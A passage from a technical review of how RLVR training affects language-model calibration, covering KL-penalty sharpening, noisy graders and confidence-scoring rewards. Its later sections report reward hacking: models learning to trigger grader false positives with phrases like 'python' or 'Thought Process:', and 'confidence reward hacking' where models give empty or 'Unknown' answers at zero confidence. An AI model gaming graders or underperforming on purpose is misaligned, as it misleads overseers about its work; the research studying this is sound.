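| 90% | 98% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

A stronger penalty reduces the overconfidence, but no finite penalty removes it. At β = 0.1, the overconfidence peaks at about 32 percentage points, for outcomes with a true probability between 60% and 65%. It is smaller for near-certain outcomes, whose probabilities can't be exaggerated much, and for near-ties, where the difference in reward is small.

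Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, the error in the example is that the update treats the training outcomes as new evidence favouring A by more than seven to one, when they only confirmed the model's existing 60%. The strength of this supposed evidence comes from β, which a developer chose for other reasons.

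The formula describes the endpoint of training, which doesn't depend on the number of episodes. In many recent runs, developers drop the penalty, so the only endpoint is certainty. Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero, as did Wang and colleagues, who cite earlier findings that it holds training back. How far the probabilities sharpen then depends mainly on when training stops.

### Learnable problems and new ones

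If sharpening always did this much damage, models trained with RLVR would be badly calibrated even on their training problems. They needn't be, because a problem with a fixed, learnable answer behaves quite differently from a random outcome. Dymetman gives the formula for this case. If the starting model solves a problem with probability s, the best policy solves it with probability

s · exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β)).

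With β = 0.1, a model that used to solve a problem 10% of the time ends up solving it 99.96% of the time. Its probability on the right answer and its accuracy rise by the same amount, so confidence near 100% is justified on problems like this.

Ma and colleagues suggest how the high confidence that reward training produces on mastered problems spreads to other problems. A model's outputs change gradually with its input, so a problem that closely resembles a mastered one also gets an answer with very high probability, even though a single changed digit can make that answer wrong. This mechanism is plausible, but they don't estimate how far from the training problems it reaches.

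Their results on separate test problems do fit it. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy and the positive calibration error (PCE) of its answer probabilities on each of their five sets of mathematics problems, from easiest to hardest. PCE counts only overconfident bins.

| Test set | Accuracy before and after | PCE before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | 84.7%, 90.4% | 0.078, 0.104 |
| **AMC 2023** | 63.2%, 76.1% | 0.255, 0.277 |
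| **AMC 2024** | 49.4%, 63.9% | 0.315, 0.370 |
| **AIME 2024** | 27.5%, 42.5% | 0.431, 0.505 |
| **AIME 2025** | 20.0%, 29.2% | 0.483, 0.556 |

Accuracy rose on every set. PCE rose by less than 0.03 on the two easiest sets and by more than 0.07 on the two hardest. The absolute PCE values are unreliable, but the increases follow the difficulty of the sets fairly closely.

*Trained on Tokens* has a result that supports the same conclusion. Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples. Some sharpening would improve calibration here. Post-trained models were still underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on a harder set based largely on competition mathematics. Post-training included more than reward maximisation,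 so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

Reward maximisation can also narrow the variety of correct responses. In theory, training with a very weak KL penalty should produce a model that gives only correct responses, in their original proportions. Dymetman argues that real training tends not to achieve this, because a network may be unable to represent those proportions exactly but can easily concentrate on one memorised response.

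He illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine sequences are correct, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before. With β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 should have received about 49% between them.

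This collapse doesn't make the toy model overconfident, since everything it now writes is correct. But it matters to anyone who estimates confidence by sampling several responses and counting how many agree. If a model repeats one line of reasoning, its responses will agree whether or not that reasoning is sound. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models.

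### Ranking right and wrong attempts

The findings so far concern harm to calibration. Wang and colleagues instead studied discrimination, by checking whether a model's correct attempts at a problem had higher average token probabilities than its incorrect ones.

The experiments trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems. During GRPO training, accuracy on the test problems rose while this within-problem AUROC steadily fell. GSPO, a related algorithm that also computes advantages from rewards alone, had the same effect. On AIME 2025, the AUROC after GRPO was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54, close to chance, for the larger. These values are uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. A modified reward calculation that took confidence into account reached about 0.78 on the same problems with similar accuracy, so models can reach this accuracy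 without the decline in AUROC.

Their explanation begins with GRPO's advantages. Let ℓᵢ be the average log-probability per token of attempt i and Rᵢ its reward. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as they did in their runs, the update for a group of G attempts is proportional to

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean R) ∇ℓᵢ = (1/G) Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓⱼ),

where the sum on the right covers all pairs of attempts. Pairs with equal rewards drop out. For each remaining pair, the update tries to widen the gap between the log-probability of the right attempt and that of the wrong one. GRPO therefore does push towards better ranking, in a sense, although nobody designed it to.

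However, it rewards the size of the gap, whereas AUROC depends only on the gap's sign. Suppose two correct attempts each have an average log-probability of −0.9 and an incorrect one has −1.0. Both gaps are 0.1 and the AUROC is 1. Suppose training then moves the correct attempts to −0.1 and −0.7 and the incorrect one to −0.6. The average gap doubles to 0.2, but one correct attempt now ranks below the incorrect one, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. All three attempts have become more probable, which Wang and colleagues believe happens in practice as GRPO overfits easy problems.

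The average gap is what statisticians call an inconsistent surrogate for AUROC. A surrogate is a smooth quantity used in place of one that is hard to optimise directly, and it is consistent if optimising it fully guarantees the best value of the real target. Wang and colleagues prove inconsistency with a scaling argument. Multiplying every score by a large enough number makes the average gap as large as one likes, but it doesn't change the order of the attempts, so the AUROC stays the same.

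That proof shows that a better average gap doesn't guarantee better ranking, but not that ranking has to get worse. In the scaling argument, the ranking never changes. That argument can't apply literally to a language model, because the model's token probabilities must sum to 1. The equation also describes a single update on a given set of attempts, and the next set comes from a changed model. So the theory allows discrimination to fall, stay level or improve, which is compatible with what researchers have seen. AUROC rose, for example, when Ma and colleagues trained on code, at least when they pooled attempts at different problems.

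### Rescaling the probabilities afterwards

One could argue that this sharpening matters little, because a developer can flatten the probabilities after training. Anthropic's researchers largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models by adjusting a single temperature, and the KL formula helps explain why that can work.

If there are two possible answers and the model starts out calibrated, training adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds of an answer with true probability p. The original log-odds are roughly 2(2p − 1) unless p is close to 0 or 1, so training multiplies them by a nearly constant factor of 1 + 1/(2β), which is 6 when β = 0.1. Dividing the trained log-odds by a temperature of 6 therefore almost reverses the change. Training pushed outcomes with true probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to between 92% and nearly 100%, and the division returns them to 60%, 69%, 77% and 85%. This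 information could be recovered because training kept the outcomes in their original order.

Any rescaling that always maps higher confidence to higher confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't help a model that has become more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones. It would not have raised the AUROC of 0.54 that Wang and colleagues measured.

Training can also leave the model more confident on types of question where it is less accurate. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on one type, and training raises its confidence there to 92%. On another type, which training barely affects, it is right 80% of the time and still has 80% confidence. The model is now more confident in its less reliable answers, and no single temperature can reverse that order. Separate corrections for each type would work, given graded answers of both types and a way to tell which type a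 new question belongs to.

Rescaling is harder in practice when answer probabilities get very close to 1. After training with β = 0.1, outcomes with true probabilities of 70% and 80% have answer probabilities of 99.2% and 99.94%. Anyone who can read the exact probabilities can still tell them apart, but someone who estimates confidence from ten samples will usually see ten identical answers in each case. If training continues without a penalty until both probabilities are indistinguishable from 100%, rescaling can no longer separate them.

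Ma and colleagues tried a more flexible repair, training a small neural network to predict correctness from their GRPO model's token probabilities. Averaged over the five mathematics sets, the network had an AUROC of 0.575. Its average ECE was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.248 for the model's own answer probabilities. They conclude that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representations too much to correct afterwards.

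The reported figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The GRPO model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749, so they still contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, and the added network made poor use of it. The network also learned to predict the average accuracy of each group of attempts, so its training did not push it to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. A better-designed correction might have recovered more of the information.

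## What wrong grades do to learned confidence

Developers fit corrections like these to graded answers, and the grades can be wrong. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because its key has "1/2", and a test suite may pass a program that fails on an input the tests don't cover.

A grader's false positive rate f is the share of wrong work that it passes, and its false negative rate n is the share of right work that it fails. Youden's index, J = 1 − f − n, is the pass rate of right work minus the pass rate of wrong work. A perfect grader has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong work passes more often than right work.

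### How much error a correctness reward tolerates

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what GRPO learns from a grader that makes random errors, with a probability that depends only on whether the work is right. On average, right work earns 1 − n and wrong work earns f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between these averages, J, matters. When J is positive, training moves probability from wrong attempts to right ones, usually more slowly than with a perfect grader. When J is zero there is no systematic movement, and when J is negative training favours wrong attempts.

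They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test suite's pass/fail results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| f | n | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
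| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

With f = 0.2 and n = 0.1, the model improved nearly three quarters as much as it did with perfect grades. The theory also predicts that noisy runs with positive J eventually catch up with clean ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because every run stopped after two passes through the problems.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result on late training, but that result would suggest the opposite, because errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the reward is a better explanation. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, about 4% of attempts pass if the grader makes only false negatives, and 74% pass if it makes only false positives. The standard deviations are 0.19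 and 0.44, respectively. In their formula, the push towards right answers is J divided by the standard deviation, so it is more than twice as strong when the grader makes only false negatives.

In most other experiments, models also tolerated random errors, with some large exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one of them, Lv and others reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, by El Mansouri and others, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

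That second study used a KL penalty, with which grading errors can permanently lower accuracy instead of only slowing learning. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so J/β replaces 1/β in Dymetman's formula for the best policy. With β = 0.1, a model that starts out solving a problem 10% of the time ends at 99.96% with perfect grades, 99.2% with J = 0.7 and 69% with J = 0.3. Random errors also make answer probabilities less extreme. For an outcome that occurs 60% of the time, the trained probability is 86% at J = 0.7, compared with 92% with perfect grades. Without a penalty, training ends in certainty for any positive J.

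A wrong answer key affects every attempt at a question in the same way. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong keys that the model's attempts can match from those they can't. If no attempt matches the key, the whole group fails and the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. If some attempts match, the update reinforces that wrong answer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the more harmful type of wrong grade by replacing correct answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys replaced, accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with no keys replaced. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama models deteriorated at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

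Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that doesn't fit the theory. Purely random rewards, with J = 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some suspect the model had already seen the test problems.

### The best report under a noisy grade

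A grader can improve a model's accuracy as long as it passes right work more often than wrong work, but to teach calibrated confidence it must also pass work as often as the work is right.

Suppose that the reward scores a model's stated confidence c against the grade, using the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being right, its probability of passing is

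(1 − n)p + f(1 − p) = f + Jp.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the same relation between true and noisy rewards. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) has a general version for classifiers with any number of classes. The outcome that enters the score is a pass, so the best report is

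c* = f + Jp.

This last step is a derivation and not a published result, though it needs only the definition of a proper scoring rule. With f = 0.2 and n = 0.1, it gives these reports:

| True probability of being right | 10% | 30% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best report** | 27% | 41% | 55% | 67% | 83% |

The two agree only at p = f/(f + n), which is two thirds in this case. The model overstates its chances below that point and understates them above it. These errors can cancel when averaged over a mixed set of questions, so mean confidence can equal accuracy even when most individual reports are wrong.

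In Rad and colleagues' experiment, these error rates slowed learning moderately. The same rates inflate learned confidence by 17 points on work that succeeds 10% of the time, because 27% of that work receives a passing grade. As with a biased reward model, more grades don't remove the error, because they only bring the observed pass rate closer to 27%.

A model trained this way reports confidence that matches its chance of passing the grader. If a developer measures its calibration with the same grader, the ECE will be close to zero, and a model that reports the true probabilities that its answers are correct will look worse. This can happen wherever researchers treat the grader's verdict as the outcome. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines its calibration measures this way.

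*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives an example of a wrong grade reversing a comparison between two methods of assigning confidence. One method gave a right answer 100% confidence and the other gave it 72%. Their true Brier scores were 0 and 0.08, so the first did better, since lower scores are better. But an exact-match checker marked the answer wrong, which changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.52 and made the second method look much better. When a checker keeps making errors in the same direction and one method is consistently less confident, these distortions add up instead of cancelling.

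If f and n are the same for all questions and J is positive, c* rises with p, so the errors leave discrimination intact.

The formula describes the best report, but training may not reach it. A noisy grade is partly a random outcome, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models highly overconfident when they learned to predict random outcomes. PPO and a third algorithm, RLOO, produced well-calibrated models with the same type of reward. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *EmoCaliber* (2025) attributes severe overconfidence in a model that judged emotions in images to the same step.

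### A test with wrong training labels

An experiment on a small classifier nearly tests the formula, although it used supervised training. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of its 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. The wrong labels were either random or confusable, meaning the wrong option that models trained on clean labels ranked highest.

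The last column applies f + Jp to the measured accuracies. Random replacement changes a share n of the labels, and with K options the replacements match a given wrong answer at rate f = n/(K − 1). The ranges cover 3 to 12 options and, for confusable labels, f from 0 to 0.2.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Predicted by f + Jp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.070 | +6.6 points | 0 |
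| 10%, random | 86.7% | 0.064 | −4.6 | −8 to −9 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 0.131 | −12.3 | −15 to −16 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 0.244 | −24.3 | −27 to −30 |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 0.089 | −7.2 | −12 to −16 |

With random errors in 10% of the grades, accuracy hardly changed, but mean confidence fell by about 11 points. ECE hardly changed either, because the model went from moderately overconfident to moderately underconfident.

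The formula predicts the size of the shift fairly well. In the runs with random errors, confidence was about 3 to 6 points higher than predicted, which may reflect the overconfidence the model also had with clean labels. But each noisy result comes from a single run. The training procedure also used partly wrong labels to adjust the model's temperature, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of the labels on the rest of the training.

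*ProSelfLC* (2022) found a shift in the same direction in image classifiers. As the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 40%, confidence fell further below accuracy, at least until the networks began to memorise the wrong labels. Wrong grades therefore don't always make a model overconfident, and a grader that mostly fails correct work makes it underconfident.

### Measured error rates

Rule-based answer checkers are of this type. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Huang and others in which such checkers had an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, so n was between 7% and 14%. Almost every mathematics answer that the checkers passed was right. On general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58, so n was between 42% and 65%. Results also depend heavily on configuration. In a separate audit, four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers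 that were mathematically identical to the key.

Xu and others audited 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were right. This figure is often quoted, and Cai and colleagues' opening diagram presents it as a false negative rate of 38%, but n is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If a checker passes 500 right answers and rejects 500 others, of which 38.5% are right, n is about 28%.

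Test suites more often make the opposite error and pass incorrect code. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, passed 15.3% of the samples that a more thorough suite rejected. Only about half of those passed samples turned out to be wrong, so the more thorough suite had errors too. Tests written by a language model can instead reject correct code. In one attempt to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

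Language models used as judges tend to pass too many answers, with exceptions. The next table applies f + Jp to four graders for which the survey gives both rates. Cai and colleagues measured the first two on MATH-500. The third, from El Mansouri and others, is a reward model used as a grader. The last is a weak judge that decides whether answers to science questions meet a rubric's criteria.

| Grader | f | n | J | Best report at p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 90% |
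|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based checker** | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 9% | 45% | 81% |
| **Language model as verifier** | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 39% | 59% | 79% |
| **AceMath-7B-RM** | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 8% | 31% | 55% |
| **Weak judge, science rubrics** | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | 27% | 58% | 88% |

All four have a clearly positive J, so training on any of them could improve a model's answers. But the confidence a model would learn for the same quality of work differs by more than 30 points across the four.

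Differences like these can also reduce discrimination when a model trains on several subjects. Suppose a rule-based checker has n = 0.1 on mathematics and n = 0.5 on science, both close to the measured values. A model that is right 60% of the time in mathematics and 80% in science would learn to report 54% and 40% confidence, which puts the two subjects in the wrong order.

Most of these figures come from public test sets such as MATH-500. The graders that companies use for training may be better or worse.

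### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Some grading errors depend on what the model writes. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and others built a checker for arithmetic tasks that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". After training, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage.

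Ordinary judges have exploitable weaknesses too. Zhao and others trained a model against a judge that stock phrases could fool, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". When Li and others trained on mathematics against a judge that gave only pass or fail, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Software tests may have similar gaps. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks used to evaluate models, a program that searched for weaknesses found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks with a known loophole, not the false positive rate for ordinary attempts.

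A single value of f can't describe such a grader. Suppose a checker's only error is to pass every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong answers contain it before training. An audit at that point gives f = 0.01 and J = 0.99, better than any grader in the table. If the model then learns to put the phrase in every answer, every answer passes, so f = 1 and J = 0.

If the reward also scores confidence, the model does best by reporting 100% confidence in an answer with the phrase, because the answer is certain to pass. That confidence matches the grade even if the work is wrong. At an accuracy of 0.6%, the model would be overconfident by 99.4 percentage points, and a calibration test that used the same checker would not detect the overconfidence. This is an inference, because the survey reports accuracy and reward for these runs but not confidence.

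Wrong grades can also teach a model to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. If honest answers are right 80% of the time and the checker fails 10% of the right ones, the confidence that scores best for them is 72%, while for a wrong answer that contains the phrase it is 100%. Asking the model whether its work is right, instead of whether it will pass, doesn't help if we score both reports against the same grade.

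More feedback makes this problem worse. A phrase that occurs once in 10,000 attempts will probably not appear in the first 1,000, so training has nothing to reinforce. In a million attempts it will appear about 100 times, and training can reinforce it.

Models don't exploit every systematic error. In an experiment by Zhang and others, the incomplete MBPP tests raised training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed. But the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. A model whose confidence was scored against those tests would still learn an inflated pass rate.

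### Correcting for known error rates

When f and n are known and constant, a developer can correct the reports afterwards by solving c = f + Jp for p:

p = (c − f)/J.

With f = 0.2 and n = 0.1, this correction turns 27% back into 10% and 83% back into 90%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to bins of predictions, estimating each bin's true accuracy from its accuracy on noisy labels.

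The alternative is to correct the score during training. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, devised a method for people whose forecasts can be checked only against an unreliable record of the outcome. Let S(c, 1) be the proper score for a report c when the answer is right, and S(c, 0) the score when it is wrong. The corrected scores are

- after a pass: [(1 − f) · S(c, 1) − n · S(c, 0)] / J
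- after a fail: [(1 − n) · S(c, 0) − f · S(c, 1)] / J.

Right work passes with probability 1 − n and fails with probability n. Averaging the two scores with these weights gives S(c, 1), and the same calculation for wrong work gives S(c, 0). The best report is therefore p again.

The correction makes the difference between the scores for a pass and a fail 1/J times as large as with perfect grades, so training needs roughly 1/J² times as many attempts for the same precision: about twice as many at J = 0.7, four times at J = 0.5 and a hundred times at J = 0.1. More feedback does help here, because once the correction has removed the bias, the remaining error is random and averages out.

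Cai and colleagues correct the correctness reward in a similar way, replacing the grade r with (r − f)/J. With f = 0.2 and n = 0.1, a pass earns 1.14 and a fail −0.29, which average to 1 for right work and 0 for wrong work. They apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it out. Their second method needs only n, and its training updates point in the right direction on average. That is enough for learning to answer, but calibrated confidence also requires f. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains over a rule-based reward with real graders were 1.2 to 2.8 points of accuracy.

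Both rates are hard to estimate. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project in which people forecast whether scientific findings would replicate, identifies estimating them as the remaining challenge for surrogate scoring. The direct approach is to run the grader on work that experts have already judged. Errors in the estimates carry over into the reports. If the true f is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, work that succeeds 10% of the time still gets a reported confidence of 21%.

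Liu and Chen can also estimate the rates without any known answers, from how often two or three raters agree. Their method assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another, given the true answer. AI judges badly violate this assumption, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Why the rates change during training

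Even accurate estimates of f and n can go out of date, because both depend on the work as well as the grader. Suppose a checker catches every obvious mistake and misses every subtle one, and a model's wrong answers initially include 50 obvious mistakes and 5 subtle ones. Then f is 5/55, or 9%. If training removes 45 of the obvious mistakes, f rises to 5/10, or 50%, although the checker hasn't changed. A developer who still corrects for 9% would get a report of about 50% for work that is right 10% of the time.

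Gupta and Joshi found this pattern in a verifier that worked without an answer key. Its f rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger. False negatives also varied with difficulty, from 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. These figures compare different models, not stages of one training run, so there are still few measurements of how fast the rates shift during reinforcement learning.

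Cai and colleagues update their estimate of n during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second, small verifier. The estimate assumes that every answer the first checker passed is correct, so it would miss a rise in false positives. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Occasional trusted grades are a weak defence against exploitable errors. When Egashira and others used a reliable grader at every tenth training step, accuracy that had levelled off started rising again, but later than with clean grades. They needed a reliable grader at every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

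## Training with a reward that scores confidence

To test directly whether models lack feedback or only lack the right scoring, researchers can keep the questions, algorithm and checker of an ordinary RLVR run and make the reward also depend on the confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues ran this experiment with plain RLVR as the baseline, and they call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

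### One point for a right answer, minus the Brier score

After each answer, the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

With full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. At 60% confidence they earn 0.84 and −0.36, and at zero confidence both earn 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

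p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so an honest report maximizes the expected reward. That reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Under this reward, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence q, whereas under a correctness-only reward it always scores 1 more. Being right therefore adds 1.8 to the reward at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, which may matter for learning hard problems.

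### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

The RLCR run used the same pretrained model and the same 20,000 HotpotQA questions as the RLVR run, with 32 attempts at each. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence score. For comparison, Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier, using labelled attempts by the finished RLVR model, to predict whether each attempt was right or wrong.

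| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RLVR** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| **RLVR with classifier** | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| **RLCR** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other tasks, its expected calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of RLVR but still large.

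After about 640,000 grades, the plain RLVR run had produced a model that reported near-certainty every time. The classifier then reached an ECE of 0.07 using the same kind of labels. So the correctness labels contained the information needed for calibration on this task, but RLVR did not use it to train the model's stated confidence. A longer RLVR run would have produced more labels without using them for this purpose either.

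Much of the improvement comes from correcting the average level of confidence, as it did for people who received calibration feedback. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always reports 62.1% confidence has a Brier score of 0.235, so this correction alone would have achieved most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21. The rest reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The published histograms show RLCR's confidence spread over the whole range, with many reports between 40% and 80%.

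The reward contributed far more to calibration than the written analysis, in which the model considers how it could be wrong. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. The same analysis had barely helped the plain RLVR model.

In a parallel run on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for RLVR. The classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10 and was better at separating correct from incorrect answers (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR), so having one model both answer and estimate its confidence isn't always an advantage. The grades were unusually clean because Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, to avoid checker errors that can make training unstable. With noisier grades, the model would have earned the most reward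 by reporting its chance of passing the checker rather than its chance of being correct.

They also tried a reward that doesn't score stated confidence but gives half a point for "I don't know". By the algebra of thresholds, such a reward should teach a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below one half. Consistent with this, the model had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, close to that of plain RLVR, and an AUROC of 0.61 when it was asked for its confidence and told not to abstain.

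### Wrong answers on purpose

Damani and colleagues tried rewarding calibration alone. They continued training their finished RLVR model with only the negative Brier score as the reward, and it soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy was zero, but so were its Brier score and ECE, which made it perfectly calibrated by the usual measures.

Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the point is large enough. Suppose the Brier term has weight k, so that the reward is a − k(q − a)². An honest attempt with probability p of success then earns

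p − k · p(1 − p)

on average. With k = 3 and p = 0.2, that is 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by writing nonsense. This holds whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is two thirds for k = 3 and one half for k = 2. For k = 1, the RLCR reward, an honest attempt never earns less than 0.

Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. If f(c) and g(c) are again the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, a scheme is safe if it meets these conditions:

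- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every c, which makes the honest report a stationary point of the expected reward
- this common ratio is never positive, so confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one
- at confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition prevents hacking. An honest model's expected reward is p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p), and under the first condition its derivative with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this difference is smallest near p = 0. If it isn't negative there, a better chance of success never reduces the expected reward. For the weighted Brier reward, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so k must not exceed 1.

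The correctness-only reward also meets all three conditions, because they allow rewards that don't depend on confidence. If the common ratio is strictly negative, the honest report is the only best one. The logarithmic score always fails the third condition, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches zero. A developer can fix this by keeping reports away from 0 and 1 and giving the logarithmic term a small enough weight.

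Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows accuracy on the hardest BigMath problems, medium-difficulty DeepMath problems, and a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only** | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
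| **Brier term, weight 1** | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| **Brier term, weight 2** | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| **Logarithmic term, weight 1** | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With a weight of 2, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up on questions it is likely to get wrong. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and on DeepMath it gave up altogether.

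On BigMath, the model did not learn to give bad answers with very low confidence, although its chances on many of the hard problems must have been below one half. The incentive to cheat this way evidently isn't enough. A model presumably also has to try the combination before training can reinforce it, and more attempts would make that more likely, as with exploitable errors in a grader. A developer who tracks only expected calibration error (ECE) would not notice the cheating, because it improves ECE. Overall accuracy can also keep rising while the model gives up on its hardest questions.

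Rewards that are all highest when a model reports its confidence honestly can still leave models with different biases. Tan and colleagues built a family of such rewards that differ in how steeply they punish overconfidence and underconfidence. Rewards with a milder penalty for overconfidence tended to produce more confident models. One of them, almost flat near the honest report, left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only slightly less overconfident than the correctness-only reward did. Knowing that the honest report earns the highest reward is therefore not enough to predict how a model will report its confidence after a training run of ordinary length.

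### The dispute over accuracy

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 points on mathematics. Researchers who reran the method found larger losses. Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, DCPO, on mathematics and code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reran both to compare them with a third method, CREDO. Both of these papers trained Qwen3-8B.

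| Accuracy and ECE | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
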